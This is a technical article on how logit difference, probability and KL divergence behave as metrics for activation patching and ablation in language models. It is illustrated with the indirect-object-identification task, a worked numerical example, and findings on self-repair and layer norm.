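# Logit difference, probability and KL divergence as metrics for causal interventions in language models

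## Interventions, model outputs and the three metrics

A causal intervention on a language model changes some of the numbers the model computes while turning an input text into a prediction. A researcher overwrites these numbers, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. If overwriting one component disrupts a behaviour, or restores a disrupted one, that is evidence that the component helps produce the behaviour. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. The most common form is activation patching, in which the replacement numbers come from a run of the same model on a different text.

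A language model outputs a list of scores, one for every piece of text that could come next. To compare components, a researcher needs a single number for each, and a metric is the rule that turns the list into that number. The three most common metrics in the literature are logit difference, probability and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Logit difference subtracts the score of a wrong answer from the score of the right one. Probability measures how likely the model makes the right answer. KL divergence measures how far the whole set of predictions has moved from the original one. The choice of metric can change the findings. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a badly chosen metric can mislead, especially in exploratory work, when the researcher does not yet know which components to expect.

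### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that most early patching experiments used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model assigns every one of them a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$,

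$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the softmax, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so a logit of 15 can be interpreted only relative to the other logits.

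The models in question are transformers, and their internal layout matters for what follows. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token at that position (its embedding). Each layer then adds to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector after layer $l$ is

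$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m^{(l)}$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network). Attention consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all.

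After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream (layer norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Since that stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from components such as heads and MLPs, apart from the rescaling. These direct contributions can be read off, but they don't include the effect that a head in an early layer has by changing what all the later heads and MLPs receive. An intervention measures both effects, because the model recomputes everything that comes after the change.

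### A task with two candidate answers

Much of the evidence about metrics comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next token, "Mary", is the answer token, and "John", the wrong name researchers compare it with, is the foil token. The task suits experiments on metrics because the answer is one token long and has an obvious wrong alternative.

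*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name movers" copies the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the score of the name they attend to, and so the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that such heads protect the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong. Negative components like these are a recurring difficulty for metrics.

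The same work reported that, over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. Yet the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. If the two names were the only possible continuations, a logit difference of 3.56 would give the correct one a probability of about 97%. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages over many prompts, but most of the remaining probability must be on tokens that are neither name. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) ran the task on GPT-2 small again and reported an accuracy of 79.7%. This figure is presumably lower because it requires the correct name to score higher than every other token, while Wang and colleagues' 99.3% only requires it to score higher than the wrong name. Measured performance on the task therefore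 depends on the metric even before anyone intervenes on the model.

### Ablation, and patching in two directions

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation therefore replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes the information that varies across the set while keeping what is constant. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that a head's output could still indicate that a name should come next, but not which one.

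Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another real prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that zeros and averages push the model into internal states that no real text would produce.

Activation patching makes the second prompt part of the design. It takes three runs:

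1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt ("... John gave a drink to"), and the researcher stores its activations, which are the outputs of its internal components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt with another answer. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts while the researcher overwrites chosen activations with those from the other run.

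The answer token is the same in all three runs. "Mary" scores high in the clean run and low in the corrupted run, and its score in the patched run usually falls between the two. Repeating the patched run for every head, or for every layer at every position, shows which activations carry the difference between the two prompts.

Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find what restores the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find what breaks it, so it is equivalent to resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and they give a toy case. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if both A and B are intact. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted.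 If instead either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact. Real models contain both arrangements. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads partly replace the usual name movers when those are disabled.

The altered prompt also determines what an experiment can detect. Swapping the two names preserves everything the prompts share, including the grammar that calls for a name, so patching does not detect the components that handle it. Replacing both names with new ones tests more at once. Instead of using a second prompt, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This noise does not suggest a particular wrong answer to use as the foil token, which is a problem for any metric that needs one. When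 Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two kinds of corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, they had to take the foil token from the prompt pairs to compute a logit difference for the noised prompts.

### How the metrics entered the literature

Probability was the first of the three metrics to be used, though as a ratio rather than in its now usual form. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 by measuring the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" was about 3.1% and that of "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is 92.6 for this pair of sentences. The logarithm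 of such a ratio is exactly a logit difference, which here changes from about −2.0 to about 2.6. Vig and colleagues found that their conclusions also held with the difference between the two probabilities and with two measures of distance between distributions over "he" and "she".

Meng and colleagues used the probability of a single token to study where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city of the Space Needle. Corrupting the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one clean vector at the last word of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same word recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. From these results, they argued that MLPs in the middle layers store the facts.

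Wang and colleagues then made logit difference the working metric of circuit analysis. They reported the probability of the correct name to describe the model's performance, but identified the heads in the IOI circuit by their effect on the logit difference.

KL divergence was used to measure the effects of interventions before it was used to find circuits. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased linguistic information from the internal vectors of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions before and after. They wanted a measure that covered the whole distribution as well as the correct word. Erasing fine-grained information about parts of speech gave a divergence of 7.63, compared with 4.61 for erasing an equal number of random directions. Erasing information about where phrases begin gave 0.01. Conmy and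 colleagues (2023) later used KL divergence as the main metric in an automatic search for circuits. Their algorithm removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if its removal raises the divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold. They also reported that earlier projects had used logit difference for IOI, a difference in probability for a task about comparing years, and negative log-probability for a task about repeated text.

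None of the three metrics has since displaced the others. *For What Reason?* (2026) patches activations and scores the result by the logit difference between "able" and "unable". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternative answers from the logit of the original answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) measures the difference between the probabilities of two conflicting answers, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports both a probability difference of this kind and the logit difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that cannot exceed 0.693.

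### Definitions

Let $a$ be the answer token and $b$ the foil token, and let the subscripts cl, co and pt mark the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_a - z_b = \ln P(a) - \ln P(b).$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when their logarithms are subtracted. "Logit difference" and "log-probability difference" are therefore the same quantity. A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the answer than to the foil.

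The probability metric is $P(a)$ itself, a number between 0 and 1.

The KL divergence of a run with output distribution $P$ from the clean run is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

KL divergence compares each token's clean probability with its probability in the other run. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the whole vocabulary and weighted by the clean probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. Computing KL requires a clean run but no answer token or foil.

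The patching effect is the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the run that the researcher patched. For denoising, following Zhang and Nanda, the three effects are

$$\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{pt}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{co}}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{pt}}(a) - P_{\mathrm{co}}(a), \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{co}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{pt}}.$$

The sign of KL is reversed because a smaller divergence means better recovery, so a positive effect means recovery on all three metrics. In noising, the starting point is the clean run, whose divergence from itself is zero, so the effect is $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{pt}}$ and a positive value means damage.

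Raw effects come in different units. To compare them, researchers often divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For denoising and any metric $M$, this normalised effect is

$$\frac{M_{\mathrm{pt}} - M_{\mathrm{co}}}{M_{\mathrm{cl}} - M_{\mathrm{co}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and a value of 1 means it recovered everything. The result is negative if the patch moves the metric away from its clean-run value, and greater than 1 if the patch moves the metric past that value.

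### One example, scored three ways

A made-up example illustrates the metrics on the IOI prompt above, using a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the clean run, the logit is 15 for "Mary", 12 for "John" and 0 for every other token. The softmax denominator is the sum of $e^{15}$ (about 3,269,017), $e^{12}$ (about 162,755) and $e^0 = 1$ for each of the remaining 50,255 tokens, which is about 3,482,027. "Mary" therefore has a probability of 0.939, "John" 0.047, and all other tokens together 0.014.

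The corrupted run swaps the two names, so "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" has 15. The logit difference goes from 3 to −3, and the probability of "Mary" goes from 0.939 to 0.047. Every other token is as likely as before, so only the two names contribute to the KL divergence. The log ratio of clean to corrupted probability is 3 for "Mary" and −3 for "John". Weighting these by the clean probabilities and adding them gives 2.676 nats.

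We consider four patches. A, B and D are denoising patches, which act on the corrupted run. A raises the logit of "Mary" by 2, B lowers it by 2, and D makes all 50,257 logits equal. C is a noising patch, which acts on the clean run. It lowers the logits of both names by 4.

| Run | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL from clean (nats) | Effect on logit difference | Effect on probability | Effect on KL |
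|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0.939 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Corrupted | −3 | 0.047 | 2.676 | – | – | – |
| A: "Mary" +2, in the corrupted run | −1 | 0.266 | 1.060 | +2 | +0.219 | +1.616 |
| B: "Mary" −2, in the corrupted run | −5 | 0.007 | 4.513 | −2 | −0.040 | −1.836 |
| D: all logits equal, in the corrupted run | 0 | 0.00002 | 10.405 | +3 | −0.047 | −7.729 |
| C: both names −4, in the clean run | 3 | 0.529 | 0.515 | 0 | −0.409 | 0.515 (damage) |

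Patches A and B move the same logit by the same amount in opposite directions, so their effects on logit difference are equal in size. Measured by probability, A's effect is more than five times as large as B's, because the probability of "Mary" starts at 0.047 and B can lower it by no more than that. Measured by KL divergence, B's effect is somewhat larger than A's. A ranking of components by effect size would therefore depend on the metric.

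The metrics differ on whether patch D helps or harms. D removes everything the model had computed about the next token, leaving "Mary" with a probability of 1 in 50,257. The logit difference rises from −3 to 0 because "John" loses its lead, which makes D look like the most helpful of the three denoising patches. But the probability of "Mary" falls slightly, and by KL divergence, which has no upper limit, D does by far the most damage of any patch in the table.

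The metrics still conflict after normalising. A recovers 0.33 of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs by logit difference, 0.25 by probability and 0.60 by KL. For B the figures are −0.33, −0.05 and −0.69, and for D they are 0.50, −0.05 and −2.89.

Patch C poses the opposite problem. It lowers the logits of both names equally, so the logit difference stays at exactly 3 and shows no effect. But the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.939 to 0.529, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to tokens that are not names. Filtering out C may well help someone studying how the model chooses between John and Mary, but someone using logit difference to study why the model expects a name at all would miss the component they need to find.

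## What logit difference isolates and what it lets through

Patch C left the logit difference unchanged because the metric depends on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, not on their sum. The logit difference is the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, which equals the log-odds of the answer against the foil, $\ln(P(a)/P(b))$. Given that the next token is one of the two, the probability that it is the answer is $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$, which is 0.50 at a logit difference of 0, 0.73 at 1 and 0.95 at 3.

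Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the logit difference nor the probabilities, but it changes the answer's raw logit by that constant. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, found such a shift in Olmo 7B Instruct, where layer 31 boosts the logits of all tokens without affecting the probabilities. Someone who tracked only the raw logit of the correct letter would conclude that this layer promotes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the raw logit somewhat unprincipled for this reason, though they find that it tends to work in practice, especially if the logits are centred to have a mean of zero. A centred logit is itself a difference between a token's logit and the average logit across the vocabulary.

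### The share that each component writes

The logit difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream. With $u$ for a token's unembedding vector and $h$ for the final residual stream, subtracting one logit from another gives a single dot product:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot h}{s} + k.$$

Here $s$ is the number by which layer norm divides the stream, and $k$ is a constant that comes from its learned bias. The vectors $u$ absorb its other fixed parts. Since $h$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, which we can call $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the difference splits into one term for each:

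$$\mathrm{LD} = k + \sum_i \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot c_i}{s}.$$

Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution. It takes a single ordinary run of the model, whereas patching takes a new run for every component. Probability has no comparable breakdown, because the softmax exponentiates the whole sum and divides by a total over the vocabulary.

The constant $k$ can be large. In *Attribution Patching*, which describes a faster approximation to patching, Nanda reports that $k$ gives "John" an advantage of about 1 logit over "Mary" in GPT-2 small, when the whole logit difference on the task is about 3. This bias arises because "John" is the more common token. It cancels in any patching effect, because one run is subtracted from another, but it distorts the logit difference of a single prompt. Nanda corrects for this by averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped, so that the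 bias raises the logit difference in one prompt and lowers it in the other.

Direct attribution also works in models far larger than GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. The task was to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For each component, they took its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to the four letters' logits. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive contributions. Patching in all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions.

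Patching the same components one at a time showed that their total effects followed their direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but one of their guesses was that later layers weaken logits that have become too strong. Head 18 in layer 24, by contrast, had a large total effect, mostly through its influence on other heads. It carries information about the correct answer's content to the last position, where later heads use that information to select the letter.

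A component's direct share can also mislead if a later component erases what it wrote into the residual stream, because the two contributions to the logits largely cancel. Either one alone looks like a strong push towards or against the answer, but together they contribute very little. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this in a small model, GELU-4L. To isolate the erasure, the researchers compared the later component's normal output with its output when they removed the earlier component's contribution from the stream.

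Researchers still use the method. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution further by the earlier tokens it came from, to measure how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token's logit.

### Are logits the natural unit?

Heimersheim and Nanda make a more ambitious argument for logit difference. They argue in three steps that logits and their differences are the natural unit for a transformer.

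1. The residual stream is a sum, and each component acts by adding something to it.
2. The logit difference corresponds to a direction in the stream, up to layer norm, so anything a component adds to the stream also adds some amount to the logit difference.
3. A component can therefore easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, such as 1. It can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because what it would have to write depends on what all the other components have written.

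They illustrate this with a hypothetical component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, it always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, "Mary". Its effect on probability depends on the initial logit difference. If the two names were the only candidates and had equal logits, the component would raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 73%. If "Mary" already led by 3 logits, the probability would rise from 95% to 98%. The component does the same thing in both cases, but only the logit difference gives its effect the same value.

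The first step describes the architecture and is hard to dispute. The second is sound as long as the rescaling stays roughly constant. The third is an empirical claim about what components tend to do, and Heimersheim and Nanda note an exception for components whose output depends on the current logit difference. They add that the unit still seems to work well in practice.

In GPT-2 small, the exception affects the task that most of the evidence comes from. According to Nanda, setting the output of one name mover (head 9 in layer 9) to zero markedly increases the direct contributions of a backup name mover and a negative name mover in later layers. These heads respond to what earlier heads have written. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this kind of self-repair in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that writes 3 logits would lower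 the final difference by only about 0.9. The logit difference is still a convenient unit for adding up direct contributions, but a component's patching effect may not equal what it wrote.

The argument also leaves open which behaviour a researcher should explain. A unit may suit the mechanism but omit part of the behaviour, as with patch C.

### What the subtraction cancels

A model processing an IOI prompt does more than choose between two names. Nanda's list includes recognising English text, registering that this is the second clause of a sentence, copying any name that has already appeared, and working out that the next word should be a name. Most of these processes should favour "John" and "Mary" about equally, and whatever they add to both logits cancels in the difference.

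Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical head that boosts the logits of all names. The head is important to the model's output, but in their view it does not belong to the IOI circuit, because it does not favor one of the two names over the other. It may still appear important when measured by probability or the logit of "Mary" alone, but not when measured by logit difference. Patch C is the same case in reverse.

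They note, however, that the head won't show up on any metric if the intervention doesn't affect it. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the head should do much the same in both runs, so the choice of prompts provides most of the control. The metric matters more when the second prompt is very different from the first, or when ablation removes the head's output.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a division of labour of this kind in Olmo 7B Instruct. On questions that ask for the best continuation of a text, the MLP outputs raised the logits of all the answer letters, but the difference between the predicted letter and the closest other letter stayed near zero. That difference came from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29. With logit difference alone, the MLPs would seem to contribute almost nothing. The raw logits show that the MLPs raise the answer letters, but not whether they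 also raise the rest of the vocabulary, which would make the increase meaningless. Partly for this reason, Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities throughout.

### Three patches that score too well

Logit difference can also give a patch a high score for the wrong reason. Adding two denoising patches to the earlier made-up example shows three ways this happens. Patch E lowers the logit of "John" by 2 instead of raising that of "Mary". Patch F gives both names their clean logits but also raises "the" to a logit of 25. The last column replaces "John" as the foil with "Alice", a name that does not occur in the prompt and has a logit of 0 in every row.

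| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Effect on logit difference | P(Mary) + P(John) | Effect with "Alice" as the foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | – | 0.986 | – |
| A: "Mary" +2 | 14 | 15 | +2 | 0.989 | +2 |
| E: "John" −2 | 12 | 13 | +2 | 0.923 | 0 |
| D: all logits 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0.00004 | −12 |
| F: names as in the clean run, "the" at 25 | 15 | 12 | +6 | 0.00005 | +3 |

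**Lowering the foil.** Patches A and E have the same effect on the logit difference, though only A raises the logit of "Mary". Nanda describes how this can happen in a real model, using a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower (answer "Paris") and a corrupted one about the Colosseum (answer "Rome"). Patching the residual stream has a strong effect at two different positions in the landmark's name. Nanda speculates that the model recognises the two landmarks at different tokens, so patching one position would add the information that this is the Eiffel Tower, while patching the other would only remove the information that this is the Colosseum. Both patches raise the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome". IOI largely avoids this problem because the model uses the same circuit for both prompts.

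Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two tokens individually. In the example, the logits clearly separate the two patches, since the logit of "Mary" rises from 12 to 14 under A and stays at 12 under E. But the log-probability of "Mary" rises almost as much under E (from −3.06 to −1.39) as under A (from −3.06 to −1.32), because most of the probability that "John" loses goes to "Mary", the only other likely token. When the two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the logits are the more useful check, provided they are centred.

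Lowering the foil's logit can be part of the mechanism rather than an artefact. The hypothetical component in the natural-unit argument, for example, works by marking down the repeated name. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change over all four options, because some components may support the correct answer by lowering the wrong ones. (It warns that a "simple logit difference" would overlook these components, but it uses that phrase for the change in one token's logit between two runs.) Reporting the two logits separately shows whether the correct answer's logit rose or the foil's fell. Researchers need further experiments to learn whether a drop in the foil's logit is part of the mechanism or just damage.

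Patch D ruins the model's output but still recovers half of the logit difference because of how the foil is usually chosen. *Beyond Patching*, for instance, uses the corrupted prompt's answer as the foil, so a working circuit gives a positive difference on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. A model with no preference between the two answers gives a difference of zero, which lies between those values. Nanda points out that zeroing the logits therefore recovers 50% for symmetric prompts, where the difference goes from $-x$ to $x$.

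Milder damage earns a proportionate share. If a patch shrinks all logits by a factor $r$ between 0 and 1, the difference goes from $-x$ to $-rx$, and the normalised effect is

$$\frac{-rx + x}{2x} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Uniform shrinkage can thus produce any score up to 0.5, a range that includes many single-component effects. Shrinkage alone can't explain a score above 0.5, because the answer's logit must then be higher than the foil's.

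The same problem arises when a researcher patches to change the model's choice of name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the percentage of the IOI logit difference that a patch removes. A score of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and a higher score means the model now tends to prefer the other name. The paper argues that this measure reflects a patch's success better than the share of flipped predictions, since a patch can remove about half of the difference while flipping almost no predictions. This sensitivity to partial effects is useful in exploratory work, but it also means that partial damage to the model can raise the score.

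The total probability of the two tokens reveals the worst cases, falling from 0.986 in the corrupted run to 0.00004 after patch D. For milder damage, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, suggests a more general safeguard, which is to patch unrelated states as a control, because a patch may recover the metric for an accidental reason. If an unrelated activation recovers as much of the logit difference as the one under study, the recovery is weak evidence about the mechanism.

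**Moving probability to a third token.** Patch F has a perfect score because it restores the logit difference to 3, as in the clean run. But the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.99995 and would continue the sentence with it. The individual logits of "Mary" and "John" don't reveal the problem, since both have their clean values. It shows up in their total probability, which is only 0.00005, and in the rank of the answer, which falls from first in the clean run to second after the patch. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite rank as one reason for also reporting probabilities, because it determines what a model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

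This extreme shift is invented for the example, but milder shifts are probably common. On IOI, GPT-2 small already assigns a large share of its probability to tokens other than the two names without any intervention, and a patch could increase that share.

### The foil sets the question

The last column of the table shows how much the measured effects depend on the choice of foil. With "Alice" in place of "John", patch A keeps its effect of +2, but E falls to 0 because lowering the logit of "John" doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "Alice". Patch D, which was second-best with "John" as the foil, now has an effect of −12. Patch C, which acts on the clean run and had no effect with "John" as the foil, now has an effect of −4. Only patch F still looks like a full recovery, and it would with any foil except the token that has become the top prediction.

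Nanda proposes using a foil from outside both prompts for facts. "Paris" minus "Berlin" might be more principled than "Paris" minus "Rome", because there is no particular reason why a patch that merely breaks the model's knowledge of the Colosseum would raise "Paris" above "Berlin". Berlin is still a capital, so the comparison controls for components that promote capital cities. However, such a foil can't show how the model rejects the tempting wrong answer, which is most of what there is to explain in IOI. For example, the component that lowers the logits of repeated names would contribute nothing to a logit difference measured against "Alice", a name in neither prompt.

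Some tasks leave little choice about which wrong answer to subtract. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference for IOI and for a task about single and double quotation marks, where the correct and incorrect answers are both single tokens, and uses a difference in probability for its other tasks. Most facts have no obvious wrong answer to compare against. A multiple-choice question has three wrong letters, and the choice of what to subtract then determines what the study is about.

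In their study of Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues could compare the correct letter's logit with the average logit over the whole vocabulary or over just A, B, C and D. The four-letter comparison misses components that favor the letters as a group, regardless of which is correct. They chose it because they wanted to study how the model finds the correct option rather than how it comes to answer with a letter. They write that a full investigation would need both.

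## Scale and saturation in logit difference

Even with a well-chosen foil, the logit difference has no upper limit, and equal increases in it don't correspond to equal changes in the model's behavior. If the answer and the foil were the only possible tokens, logit differences of 3, 6 and 9 would give the answer a probability of 0.953, 0.9975 and 0.9999. The increase from 3 to 6 adds 4.5 percentage points, while the equal increase from 6 to 9 adds only about 0.2.

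### Prompts with a near-certain answer

An average over prompts can therefore depend mostly on prompts that the model already answers with near certainty. Suppose the logit difference is 9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. Ablating head X lowers only the first, from 9 to 6, and ablating head Y lowers only the second, from 0.5 to −0.5. The mean effect is −1.5 for X and −0.5 for Y, so X looks three times as important. Yet with X ablated, the model still prefers the right answer on both prompts, about as strongly as before, whereas ablating Y makes it prefer the wrong answer on the second.

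Whether this is a fault depends on the question. X contributes 3 logits, and someone mapping the mechanism would want to know that. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a strength that logit difference still tracks the model's confidence when probability barely changes. But someone who wants to know which heads determine the model's answers would do better to start with Y.

The IOI results for GPT-2 small fall in the range where probability saturates. At the average logit difference of 3.56, one more logit raises the correct name's share of the two names' probability by less than 2 percentage points. Because the correct name already has the higher logit on almost every prompt, patching on this task largely measures the size of its lead, and only rarely which name is ahead.

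Counting the prompts on which the preferred token changes would separate X from Y. However, Heimersheim and Nanda describe a weakness of all discrete metrics that also applies to this count. If several heads each contribute a little, the count may be zero for all of them, or nonzero only for the head that happens to push the logit difference past zero. Plotting each prompt's effect against its starting logit difference avoids both problems, but it doesn't provide a single number that makes components easy to rank.

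### Layer norm and the size of the residual stream

The logit difference can also change when a component writes nothing in favour of either token. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by $s$, a number proportional to the stream's size. If a patch changes $s$ to $s'$ and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was, the new difference is

$$\mathrm{LD}' = k + \frac{s}{s'}\,(\mathrm{LD} - k),$$

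where $k$ is again the constant from layer norm's bias. Leaving $k$ aside, a larger stream shrinks every logit difference in the vocabulary by the same factor, and a smaller stream enlarges them all.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that ablation often has this side effect. They had expected later attention heads and MLPs, like IOI's backup heads, to account for nearly all self-repair, but part of it came from layer norm. For a head whose output no later component reads, they derive the change in the correct token's logit $z$ as

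$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. The second term is the loss one would expect. The first is an amplification of everything already in the logit, and it is positive if the ablation makes the stream smaller. Subtracting the same equation for the foil gives a version for the logit difference.

Suppose a head contributes 1 to the logit difference, and removing it also makes the stream 5% smaller. Rushing and Nanda mention a reduction of about this size for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. If the full difference is 4, it falls to $3/0.95 = 3.16$, a drop of 0.84. If it is 10, it falls to 9.47, a drop of 0.53. If it is 20, it doesn't fall at all, because $19/0.95 = 20$. The head's measured effect therefore ranges from 0.84 to 0, even though it contributes the same amount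 each time.

Rushing and Nanda attribute the shrinkage to components often writing in similar directions. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, and a replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. They checked this on head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. They ablated it over a million tokens and kept the 2% on which it contributed most to the correct answer. The ratio $s/s'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. No later attention head or MLP could have caused this, because Pythia-160M runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, so neither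 comes after a last-layer head.

In many layers across several models, layer norm compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They measured the correct token's centred logit, not a logit difference. The amplification is proportional to the quantity it acts on, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a centred logit of 15 but only about 0.07 to IOI's average logit difference of 3.56. Subtracting the logit of a close foil therefore removes most of the error, while a foil 10 logits below the answer leaves an error of 0.2 logits, which Rushing and Nanda consider a meaningful fraction of a typical head's contribution.

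For an ablated head, the rescaling looks like a by-product of the intervention, but training seems to have given some other components weights that do little else. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, single units in the last MLP with large output weights and almost no direct influence on the logits. These neurons write along directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so layer norm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. This spreads the model's probabilities more evenly, which raises their entropy, but the most likely token usually stays the same.

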